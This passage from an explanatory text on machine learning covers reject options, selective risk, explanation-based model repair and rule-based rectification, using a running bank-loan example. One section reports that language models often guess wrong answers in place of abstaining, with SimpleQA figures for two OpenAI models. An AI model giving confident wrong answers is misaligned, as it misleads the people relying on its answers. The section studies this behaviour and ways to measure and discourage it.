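The coverage of a model with a reject option is the share of cases it answers. Its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a bank tests a model on five past customers and orders the predictions by confidence. The predictions at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 are right, and those at 0.85 and 0.60 are wrong.

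| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is roughly the average of the third column, which is 0.20 here. Lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both wrong predictions last and give an AURC of 0.13, so the remaining 0.07 comes from the ranking rather than the number of errors.

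*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts too much weight on errors with very high confidence. If the error at 0.85 had occurred at 0.95 instead, the AURC would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, because a single wrong answer would make the risk at 20% coverage 100%. The paper proposes averaging the last column instead, and that average would rise only from 0.16 to 0.24. The choice of measure substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of the paper's six datasets.

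To set a threshold, a bank needs a point on the curve rather than the area under it. Chow's rule requires the bank to express an hour of Alice's time and a defaulted loan in the same units, which it may not know how to do. It could instead limit the risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects predictions whose expected cost is above a threshold and, if necessary, chooses at random for cases exactly on it.

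Very low risks are hard to demonstrate. *WisdomNet* (Tran and Aygun, 2026) adds a "reject" output to a trained network and trains the network further on the cases it got wrong. The paper reports no errors among the accepted cases, with around 10% rejected. But if a test set has 900 accepted cases and no errors, the 3/n bound from the section on verification still allows an error rate of up to about 0.33%.

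### Rejecting when a check fails

The system can also use a verification query to decide whether to reject a prediction. It could check whether small changes to an applicant's data would change the prediction, and reject if they would or if the verifier runs out of time. For large networks, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues introduced a test in 2019 that needs less computation. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and abstains unless one class is clearly the most common result.

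The test has to match the errors that the bank expects. In the loan classifier, changing a single feature can reverse the prediction for any of the eight customers, so a rule that rejects every prediction that one change can reverse would reject all eight. If the bank worries only about mistakes in its records of debts, the rule can test only changes to those records. It then rejects the predictions for the four customers with low incomes, including Bob, and accepts those for the four with high incomes.

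Detavernier and De Bock change the model rather than the input. They use classifiers that learn a probability for every combination of features and class, and ask how much of that distribution an adversary would have to replace to reverse the prediction. Let Δ be the gap between the probabilities of the two leading combinations for this customer. After replacing a share ε of the distribution, the predicted class leads by (1 − ε)Δ and the adversary can add at most ε to its rival. The prediction flips when these are equal, at

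ε = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose a tenth of all customers share a profile and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.8 for them. Then Δ = 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 and the prediction withstands a replacement of 5.7%. If only one customer in a thousand has the profile, the confidence is still 0.8 but the prediction withstands a replacement of only 0.06%. By this measure, a prediction about a rare kind of customer is therefore less reliable than one about a common kind, even when the confidence is the same.

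They compared this measure and a related one with six uncertainty scores, including ordinary confidence, on 14 datasets. They report that robustness can do better than uncertainty, including when the test data differ from the training data, and that combining the two approaches can do better still. Neither approach is always better than the other.

A simpler reason to reject a prediction is that it conflicts with a rule. A monitor that checks each prediction against Alice's two rules would let through only those for 010, 011 and 111, whom her rules don't cover. The monitor ignores confidence, so it can catch high-confidence mistakes.

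Chow's rule also shows how accurate Alice's rules need to be. With two classes, when the model and one of Alice's rules disagree, exactly one of them is right. At e = 1 and r = 0.2, rejecting the prediction is better than accepting it if Alice's rule is right in more than 20% of these conflicts. A rule that is far too unreliable to make decisions itself can still be useful for choosing which cases to send to a person.

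### Rejecting predictions with poor explanations

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, argue that a model should abstain when the explanation for its prediction is poor. Their system, REX, learns from explanations that people have rated. Its inputs are the SHAP feature scores and automatic measurements of how faithful those scores are to the model and how stable they are when the explainer runs again. REX predicts whether a person would find the explanation good and rejects the case if the predicted quality is too low.

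To test it on real ratings, the researchers recruited 175 people who watch and play football. The participants rated explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score. Each of the 1,050 explanations got five ratings, and 718 remained after the researchers removed careless raters and explanations on which raters strongly disagreed.

The AUC, also used for the pneumonia models, here measured how well each method ranked good explanations above poor ones. Random guessing gives 0.5. REX reached 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative and 0.46 for the model's confidence. REX was therefore modestly informative about the quality of an explanation, while the model's confidence gave no useful information about it.

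On five other datasets, where the researchers simulated the ratings, REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. On one of them, which involved telling sleep from wakefulness, confidence scored only 0.24, meaning that more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. REX's highest scores are less impressive than they look, because the simulated ratings came partly from a fixed formula applied to the feature scores. REX receives those feature scores as input, so it could learn the formula.

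REX finds poor explanations better than confidence does, but its developers did not design it to find wrong predictions, and they suggest combining it with an ordinary reject option for that purpose. People in the football study rated how well an explanation matched the one they would have given themselves. A system trained on such ratings could accept the false but sensible explanation that customer 111 gets a loan because they repaid an earlier one, and reject a true explanation that sounds odd. It would be more useful to a bank that must give customers acceptable reasons than to one that mainly wants fewer defaults.

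### Explaining why a case was rejected

When Alice has to review a rejected case, it helps her to know what made it difficult. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) extends sufficient reasons to rejections. The classifiers it explains add up weighted features and reject a case if the total falls between two thresholds. A sufficient reason for the rejection is a smallest set of feature values that keeps the total between the thresholds whatever the other values are.

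Suppose that income a, debts b and years in the job c all run from 0 to 1. The score is 0.6a − 0.6b + 0.1c, and the bank rejects scores between −0.2 and 0.2. An applicant with 0.5 on every feature scores 0.05. With income and debts fixed at 0.5, the score stays between 0 and 0.1 for any c, so these two values are enough to force the rejection, and no other pair of the applicant's values is. Alice learns that the applicant's income and debts balance out and that time in the job could not have changed the decision, so she should ask for better evidence about the income and debts.

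These reasons tend to be longer than reasons for an ordinary prediction, because they have to keep the score from going too high as well as too low. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) computes the sufficient reason with the fewest features. For rejected cases this means solving an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem that can in theory take very long to solve. But in tests on ten datasets, the method was faster than the earlier one and gave shorter explanations. Anchors, which relies on sampling, gave even shorter explanations, but they were not always true of the model.

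### Abstention by language models

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Softmax confidence is harder to use for this decision because it applies to each word or word fragment, and it can be low just because the same fact can be worded in several ways. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced a score that avoids this problem by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how evenly the answers spread over the groups. The score is low if ten samples name the same city in different words, and high if they name six different cities, in which case the system should abstain.

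Models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.8 the deduction is 4 points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering then raises the expected score when p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8, the same threshold as in Chow's rule with e = 1 and r = 0.2.

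OpenAI published figures with the paper for two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Cost per question (e = 1, r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 0.36 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini is still wrong on more than half of the questions it answers, so it should abstain much more often.

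*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested whether 20 language models abstain, or decline to answer, when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Newer models may behave differently.

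### Uneven rejection and overloaded reviewers

Rejection may delay decisions for some groups more than others. If the training data contain few immigrants, the model will tend to have lower confidence in its predictions about them, and they will wait for a review while others get an answer at once. Rejection can also leave a group with less accurate decisions. In 2020, Erik Jones and colleagues found on five image and text datasets that rejecting low-confidence predictions can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, especially when the model relies on spurious features. For some groups, accuracy on the accepted cases even fell as the model rejected more. This can happen if the wolf classifier from the previous section labels every husky in snow a wolf with high confidence, because stricter rejection then removes other pictures and keeps those mistakes.

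A bank should therefore measure coverage and risk separately for each group. A variant of conformal prediction compares each applicant only with past cases from the same category, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that its guarantee holds within every category. Waiting times can still differ between groups, because a group whose outcomes are harder to predict will get more prediction sets that contain both classes. Equalising the waiting times would mean accepting more errors in that group.

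A dishonest bank could also reject a model's predictions to avoid lending to people it dislikes, since an endless review is harder to challenge than a refused loan. In 2025, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to give artificially low confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. They propose checking calibration on a reference dataset, where a manipulated model would be right far more often than its confidence implies.

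If Alice's team can review only 500 of 10,000 applications a week, the bank can reject at most 5% of predictions, even if Chow's rule would reject more. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this situation, in which the number of rejections is limited by how fast people can process them. The bank could send her the 5% with the highest expected cost of error. If many unfamiliar applicants arrive at once, a fixed threshold would send her team more cases than it can review, while a fixed 5% would accept more doubtful predictions. Delaying some decisions that week may be better than either.

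Reviewers also need to be able to disagree with the model. People in the experiment on replacing ingredients did much worse when they had seen a wrong suggestion, so Alice should probably judge a rejected case before she sees what the model predicted. If she reviews customers like Bob every week and overrules the model each time, the bank should consider repairing it.

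## Relearning the model from corrected explanations and data

Relearning needs examples and a loss to reduce, so to use Alice's complaint that debts are no reason to lend, the developer has to turn it into a change to the loss, a change to the examples, or a decision about which part of the model to retrain.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the loss. The user marks the features that should not matter for an example, and training then penalises the model for responding to them. The loss is

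L = −Σₙ log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log pₙ(k))² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

- The term with log pₙ(yₙ) is the ordinary error, which is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability.
- The term with λ₁ is the penalty. A_nd is 1 if the user marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative shows how strongly the class probabilities respond to a small change in that feature.
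- The term with λ₂ keeps the model's parameters θ small.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict loan repayment from income (a) and a feature b, which is 1 if a certain branch took the application. That branch's customers usually repaid, but only because its staff had screened them. The model gives the probability of repayment as p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w_a·a + w_b·b))), and both weights start at 1. Alice has marked b as irrelevant. The training step below uses a past customer with a = 1 and b = 1 who repaid, and it omits the λ₂ term.

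1. The model gives p = 0.88. The ordinary error is 0.127, and its gradient is −0.119 for both weights. Without a penalty, a step of size 1 would raise both weights to 1.119.
2. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty equals (1 − 2p)·w_b, so its square is 0.58. At λ₁ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.116, close to the ordinary error. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the two are of similar size.
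3. The gradient of the penalty is 0.064 for w_a and 0.296 for w_b.
4. The combined step raises w_a to 1.055 and lowers w_b to 0.823.

The penalty also slows the growth of the income weight, because the penalty shrinks as p moves towards 0.5. A model can therefore reduce the penalty a little just by becoming less confident.

Ross and colleagues tested how many images they had to mark to change the rule a network learned. They used small coloured images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. Without marks, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. To make it learn the other rule, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

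A user who can't say which features are irrelevant can still choose between models. The same paper describes training a series of models, each penalised for relying on the features that most influenced the earlier models' predictions. An expert then inspects the models and picks the one whose explanations make the most sense.

### Turning an objection into new examples

The penalty requires a model with gradients, which excludes decision trees. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn the objection into examples instead, so their algorithm, CAIPI, works with any kind of model. It repeats these steps:

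1. Train the model on the labelled cases.
2. Pick an informative unlabelled case, often one on which the model is unsure.
3. Show the user the prediction and a LIME explanation.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the features that should not count.
5. For each marked feature, add several copies of the case with that feature changed and the label kept, then train again.

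In Bob's case, CAIPI would ask Alice only for the right label, because she thinks the refusal is wrong. The model does grant customer 111 a loan, and LIME, computed as it was for Bob, gives the debts the highest score. Suppose Alice agrees with the decision, but her reason is that the customer has repaid an earlier loan, so she marks the debts as irrelevant. A copy of 111 without debts is 110, so CAIPI adds an example in which a customer exactly like Bob gets a loan.

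If two copies differ only in the marked feature, a linear model's scores for them differ by that feature's weight times the size of the change. If training gives both copies the same score, the weight must be 0. But the extra customer is invented, and whether they repaid is assumed. If Alice is mistaken about debts, the developer has added a false example to the data.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used pictures of clothing to compare adding corrected copies with applying the penalty. They added a small patch to each picture. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training data but was random in the test data. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch randomised, raised this to 82%. Adding three or five copies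 raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. A simulated user made the corrections and always marked the whole patch and nothing else, so real users would probably achieve less.

### Sugar beet leaves on nutrient gel

The main study by Schramowski and colleagues concerns a flaw that arose unintentionally. They photographed discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel. They trained neural networks to distinguish the two groups using either ordinary colour images or hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet the hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

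Heat maps showed that the model recognised infected samples by the gel, even when the leaf had spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but this pattern was useless for diagnosing plants in a field. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the networks with a version of the penalty that acts on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels.

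They had no test images without the flaw, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform value.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, unchanged | 89% | 87% |

In the third row, the original network did no better than chance, so the improvement to 82% is strong evidence that retraining changed what the network computes. The network may still use the gel to some extent, since its accuracy falls when the background changes, although unnatural-looking images could account for some of that fall. The repair failed on ordinary colour images, where no setting of the penalty stopped the network from using the background. The researchers suggest that the leaf itself shows the disease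 mainly at wavelengths that ordinary images do not record.

The lower accuracy on unchanged images is no surprise, for the same reason as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

### Fixing examples found by influence

If the training labels are wrong, the developer can keep the same loss function and use influence functions to find the examples to fix. The 2022 overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* cites HILDIF, a tool that uses influence functions to help people debug language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

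In the earlier example, the bank had refused four past customers like Bob and lent to one, so the model scored him at 0.2. Suppose the files show that two of the refusals were clerical mistakes. If the developer deletes those two examples, one of the remaining three is a loan and Bob's score rises to 0.33. If the developer relabels them as loans instead, three of the five examples are loans and his score rises to 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, Bob gets his loan only if the examples are relabelled. However, Alice must know the correct labels to relabel the examples, while she only needs to distrust the existing labels to have the examples deleted.

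Correcting labels does little about spurious features, which can arise even when every label is correct. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the photographs were labelled correctly, but every wolf stood in snow.

### Rebalancing groups and retraining part of the network

The developer can group the data by class and spurious feature, for example into wolves with snow, wolves without snow, huskies with snow and huskies without snow. Researchers usually judge a repair by worst-group accuracy, which *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) defines as the minimum accuracy over all groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare five repairs that use these groups or try to do without them.

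**Group DRO** tracks the error in each group during training and gives more weight to groups with larger errors. The user must label every training and validation example with its group.

**Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equally many examples from each group. It assumes that the lower layers already detect the animal as well as the snow, and that the last layer gives the snow too much weight. The user must supply group labels for enough examples to build the balanced set, and the rarest group limits the set's size.

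**P-ClArC** suppresses a concept direction. The user marks which examples of a class contain the feature. From these, the developer estimates a direction v, of length 1, along which the network's internal signals change when the feature is present. If a is the list of signals for an image and z is the average list for images without the feature, the network continues with

a′ = a − v·vᵀ(a − z).

For example, if v = (0, 1), z = (1, 1) and a = (3, 4), then a′ = (3, 1). Every image now has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that value to tell images apart. But if a valid feature lies partly along v, P-ClArC removes part of that feature too.

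**RR-ClArC** uses the same marks but retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along v. This penalty is the loss from *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied to a concept instead of individual features.

**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** resembles CAIPI. A generative model alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the true class also changed. If an altered image has lost its snow but still shows a wolf, CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "wolf". The method needs no group labels, but the expert must judge every altered image.

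CFKD can also help when a group has no examples, such as wolves without snow. The other four methods need at least some real examples that break the pattern.

### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. In most of their datasets, each rare group had only eight of the 800 training images and two validation images. The spurious features included background brightness, a watermark on portraits, and colour differences between tissue slides from two hospitals. The table shows their results averaged over nine versions of five datasets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

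| Method | What the user supplies | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | n/a | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all examples | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Marks showing where the feature occurs | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Marks showing where the feature occurs | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | A verdict on every altered image | 84.1% | 63.4% |

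CFKD performed best overall, but it also had the most help. It made four altered images for each original, so a dataset of 1,000 images required about 4,000 expert verdicts. A person spending five seconds on each would need more than five hours. The researchers instead used another model as the expert, trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have. Bender also helped develop CFKD. On one version of the tissue slides, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

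The comparison probably understates how well DFR can work, because in most datasets DFR had only 32 images for retraining, and these had to come from the original training data. With 372 images of ovarian follicles taken under a microscope, it raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Retraining the last layer might be enough for a bank with thousands of labelled cases in its rare groups.

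Labeling groups takes a lot of work because someone has to identify the spurious feature and then look for it in every example. Delzer and Bender tried to get the labels from SpRAy, which clusters heat maps, but it gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, sometimes after extensive tuning. With these labels, RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier worse, at 68.8%. The small validation sets also made it hard to choose settings, since two images are too few to tell reliably whether a repair has helped a group.

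### When the explanation changes but the model does not

Any method that penalises an explanation might produce a model that still uses the forbidden feature but has an acceptable explanation. Ross and colleagues state that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour if the explanations describe the model faithfully.

A gradient penalty can fail because a gradient describes only small changes. In the bank's data, the branch feature b is always 0 or 1. Suppose retraining produced a model that adds 3b² − 2b³ to the score. The gradient of this expression is 6b − 6b², which is 0 at both b = 0 and b = 1, so the penalty is 0 for every customer. Yet changing b from 0 to 1 still raises the score by a full point. CAIPI's copies would reveal this dependence because they make that full change.

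Suppressing a concept can fail in a similar way. Delzer and Bender warn that if the developer also retrains the layers below the suppressed direction, the network may learn to represent the feature along a different direction. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that first score human-readable concepts and then predict from those scores. Users removed the spurious concepts, but retraining on the same biased data could bring the correlations back. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, removal alone improved one model's worst-group accuracy by 2.5% and substantially reduced another's. A more targeted retraining method improved worst-group accuracy by 7.5% for the first model and 26.1% for the second.

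The sugar beet and clothing results show that the worry does not always come true, since accuracy improved in tests where the researchers changed the spurious feature itself. This is the right kind of test because a new heat map or a lower penalty only shows that training met its objective.

*UNMASK* (2026) includes a simple statistical test of this kind for text classifiers. It takes cases where the cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often than when the cue is absent. Applied to a retrained wolf classifier, the test might show that 30 of 200 huskies in snow are labelled "wolf", compared with 10 of 200 huskies without snow. The difference between these rates, 15% and 5%, is 3.3 standard errors, so the classifier almost certainly still uses the snow or something that tends to appear with it.

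The developer should run the test on unseen cases. One uncorrected network in Delzer and Bender's study had memorised the exceptions in its training data, so it classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare groups, but only 1.8% of new images in its worst group.

### Editing rules inside a neural network

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, reduce the gap between explanation and model by turning the edited explanation into the model. Their system, CoExplain, shows a neural network as a decision tree, which the user can rewrite. It then converts the tree back into a network:

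- each test in the tree, such as "income below 30,000", becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no";
- "p and q" becomes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1;
- "or" becomes a sum with an upper limit of 1.

In the loan classifier, the path "low income and debts" gives Bob max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so he gets no loan. If Alice adds a path that grants loans for "low income and no debts", the new path gives him max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The neurons for the tests use a smooth curve instead of a sharp step, so training can adjust the thresholds.

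The user can have CoExplain refine only the tree's thresholds or its whole structure. When it refines the structure, the loss combines errors on the data, differences from the predictions of the user's tree, and the estimated number of edits between the two trees. Two sliders set how closely the result must follow the user's version.

In a study, 43 university students worked on tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. For each task they received a guideline rule as background knowledge. The researchers had trained the AI on a different part of the data, so its rules conflicted with the guideline.

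| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the AI's training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on data like the guideline's | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating final rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | n/a | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Participants who could edit the explanation also understood the AI better. On house prices, with the explanation in view, those who could only read it correctly predicted the AI's decision 61.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those who edited it by hand and 87.6% for those who used CoExplain. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since people can easily predict the results of rules they wrote themselves.

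Editing brought the AI closer to the knowledge participants had been given, but made it less accurate on its original data. Whether this repaired the AI depends on whether the guideline's data or the original data better resemble the cases it will be used on. The differences in accuracy on the guideline's data were large, but the interface's overall effect on that measure was not statistically significant.

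CoExplain's explanations are still not always faithful to the network. After refinement, the user sees a new tree that imitates the network, and the two agreed on about 97% of predictions.

### When the feedback is wrong

Some CoExplain participants followed their own guesses or deferred to the AI's suggestions, and Chen, Bai and colleagues note that users who lack domain knowledge can build their mistakes into the model. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) simulated users who only relabel documents, which is a milder form of feedback. Each document went to only one of five users, so there was no second opinion. Reliable users always gave the right label, noisy users chose at random, and confused users made the same mistakes every time.

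One noisy user among five, who labeled messages at random, barely affected a classifier of newsgroup messages, and random labels clearly damaged it only when noisy users were in the majority. A single confused user, who made consistent mistakes, made the classifier substantially worse. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas the classifier learns consistent ones as a pattern. An expert with a wrong belief about lending is more like the confused user. With five copies for each marked feature, CAIPI would also turn one wrong mark into five wrong examples.

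Lockhart and colleagues tried to filter out unreliable users with a trust score, the share of a user's labels that agreed with the classifier's. The system ignored users whose score was below average. On news articles, this worked as well as knowing in advance which users were confused. On newsgroup messages, it worked less well, apparently because the classifier's early mistakes sometimes gave reliable users low scores, and the system then kept ignoring them.

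That failure matters for Alice because she is most useful where the model is wrong, and each correction she makes would lower her trust score. If she gave feedback only when she disagreed, her score would be zero. A bank could avoid this by measuring her reliability on past loans whose outcomes it knows.

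## Correcting a classifier with expert rules

The developer can add Bob's case to the training data with the label "grant" and relearn the model, but the new model may still deny him the loan. It may also change its predictions for other customers, which nobody had disputed. Coste-Marquis and Marquis instead change the classifier directly with an operation called rectification, which makes its predictions follow an expert's rules and leaves all other predictions unchanged.

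### Six requirements for a correction

Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (2021), introduced rectification by listing what any such correction should satisfy. Their six postulates amount to the following:

1. The result is still a classifier, so every instance gets exactly one answer.
2. A prediction that already agrees with what the rules demand for that instance stays the same (minimal change).
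3. After the correction, every prediction agrees with what the rules demand (success).
4. If the rules are so contradictory that no case could satisfy them, the classifier doesn't change.
5. Rewording the rules or the classifier without changing their meaning makes no difference to the predictions.
6. Only what the rules and the classifier imply about features and classes counts. Auxiliary variables have no influence.

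The rules require a particular answer if they allow it and exclude the opposite one. Alice's first rule is to grant loans to customers with a low income and no debts, and her second is to refuse customers who have never repaid a loan. Only the first rule applies to Bob, so the rules exclude a refusal and require a grant. Both rules apply to customer 100, so they exclude both answers and require neither.

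Belief revision, the standard theory of how to add new information to existing beliefs, does not meet these requirements. When the old and new information are compatible, revision joins them with "and". The loan classifier and Alice's rules are compatible because the rules allow the model's answers for customers 010, 011 and 111. But the joined formula gives no answer for the other five customers, so it is no longer a classifier.

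### Why one label allows only one correction

Coste-Marquis and Marquis prove that exactly one operation satisfies the postulates when the classifier has a single yes-or-no label, such as "grant the loan". The operation is unique because the postulates determine the answer for every customer. If the rules require the opposite of the model's answer, the success postulate requires a different answer, and only one other exists. Otherwise, minimal change keeps the model's answer.

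When a model assigns several labels, the postulates can allow more than one corrected model. Suppose that a bank's model decides about a loan and a credit card, and gives one customer the card but no loan. A new rule forbids giving this customer the card. The corrected model could give them neither product, or it could give them the loan instead. Both results satisfy all six postulates, because the postulates do not require the two labels to be independent. One operator keeps the model's decision on every label that the rules leave open. Others use a selection function, which could, for example, pick the permitted combination that the model assigns most often.

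The success postulate also guarantees less when there are several labels. The rule "this customer must get a loan or a card" does not settle either label on its own, so the postulate does not require the corrected model to follow it. If the original model offers the customer neither product, minimal change keeps that answer, even though it breaks the rule. Coste-Marquis and Marquis considered a stricter success postulate but found it incompatible with minimal change as they had stated it. They sketch another family of operators that weakens minimal change so that the stricter postulate can hold.

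### The corrected loan classifier

For a single label, the corrected model grants a loan in two situations: the rules demand it, or the old model granted it and the rules do not demand a refusal. Let φ be the old model's formula and T the conjunction of Alice's rules. Write T(grant) for the condition under which the rules allow a grant, and T(refuse) for the condition under which they allow a refusal. The new formula is

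(φ ∧ ¬(T(refuse) ∧ ¬T(grant))) ∨ (T(grant) ∧ ¬T(refuse)).

Alice's second rule allows a grant only to customers who have repaid a loan, so T(grant) is x2. Her first rule allows a refusal unless the customer has a low income and no debts, so T(refuse) is ¬x1 ∨ x3.

| Customer | Rules allow a grant | Rules allow a refusal | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | yes | grant | refuse |
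| 001 | no | yes | grant | refuse |
| 010 | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 011 | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 100 | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 101 | no | yes | grant | refuse |
| 110 (Bob) | yes | no | refuse | grant |
| 111 | yes | yes | grant | grant |

The correction withdraws the loans for 000, 001 and 101 and grants one to Bob. The formula then simplifies to x1 ∧ x2, so the model grants loans to exactly those customers who have a low income and have repaid a loan.

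Customer 100 is still refused the loan only because Alice's rules conflict in this case, which leaves the old model's decision in place. If the old model had granted the loan, the corrected model would grant it too. Alice could resolve the conflict by deciding which rule has priority.

She would need to do so before using PyXAI, because the function described in PyXAI's *Rectification* takes one rule at a time. Each rule grants or refuses a loan to everyone who meets its conditions. If Alice enters her first rule and then her second, the second overrides the first for customer 100, who is refused a loan. If she enters them in the reverse order, customer 100 gets a loan. The order does not affect the predictions when the rules never conflict.

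### Correcting a decision tree

PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* works through a tree that decides on loans from annual income, a permanent job and a repaid loan:

- with an income of at most $20,000, it refuses;
- with an income above $20,000 and up to $30,000, it grants the loan if the applicant has repaid an earlier one;
- with an income above $30,000, it grants the loan if the applicant has a permanent job or has repaid a loan.

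A decision tree with 11 nodes, counting both tests and final answers, approves an applicant with an income of $25,000, a permanent job and a repaid loan. A bank employee objects that the bank should refuse everyone with an income of at most $30,000.

1. Three paths end in "grant". Replace each of these answers with a test of whether income is above $30,000, which leads to "grant" if it is and "refuse" if it is not. This adds two nodes per path, so the tree now has 17.
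2. Remove tests whose result is already known. Two of the paths are for people with incomes above $30,000, so their answer stays "grant". The third is for people below that limit, so its answer becomes "refuse". The tree is back to 11 nodes.
3. Remove tests that no longer matter. Everyone with an income of at most $30,000 now gets a refusal, so the tree doesn't need to ask whether they earn more than $20,000 or have repaid a loan. This leaves seven nodes.

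In their paper on distilling boosted trees, Audemard and colleagues save work by changing only the paths that are compatible with the rule. Here, only one path is compatible. If a path already meets all the rule's conditions, the program replaces that path's answer. Otherwise, it adds tests for the remaining conditions.

The second step uses facts about how the tests are related, for example that an income above $30,000 is also above $20,000. Without these facts, the correction would still be right, but the tree would keep tests that can have only one result.

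For a random forest, the program corrects each tree separately, so every tree votes as the rule requires for the customers the rule covers and as before for everyone else. Coste-Marquis and Marquis also describe how to convert two-class boosted trees into weighted forests, but PyXAI's documentation lists correction of boosted trees as under development.

For a logical circuit with one label, the time to make a single correction and the size of the result grow in proportion to the combined size of the classifier and the rules. For a decision tree, both grow at most polynomially, but a long series of corrections can still make the tree much larger. In the general setting with several labels and auxiliary variables, even computing one prediction of the corrected classifier can be NP-hard.

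### Rectification compared with retraining

In the distillation study, Audemard and colleagues also compared rectification with retraining on 13 two-class problems. The boosted tree served as the oracle, which means that they treated its predictions as right. They used each rule drawn from it in one of two ways:

- rectification applied the rule to the decision tree;
- retraining generated examples that followed the rule, removed training examples that contradicted it, and built a new tree.

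The experiments started from ten decision trees per problem, and the results are medians. The table shows six of the problems, with unlimited tree depth. Both methods made the same number of corrections, enough for rectification to reach 100% agreement with the oracle.

| Dataset | Agreement at start | Agreement after retraining | Nodes at start | Nodes after rectification | Nodes after retraining |
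|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 88.8% | 94.2% | 512 | 12,273 | 941 |
| biodegradation | 85.0% | 90.9% | 183 | 76,331 | 339 |
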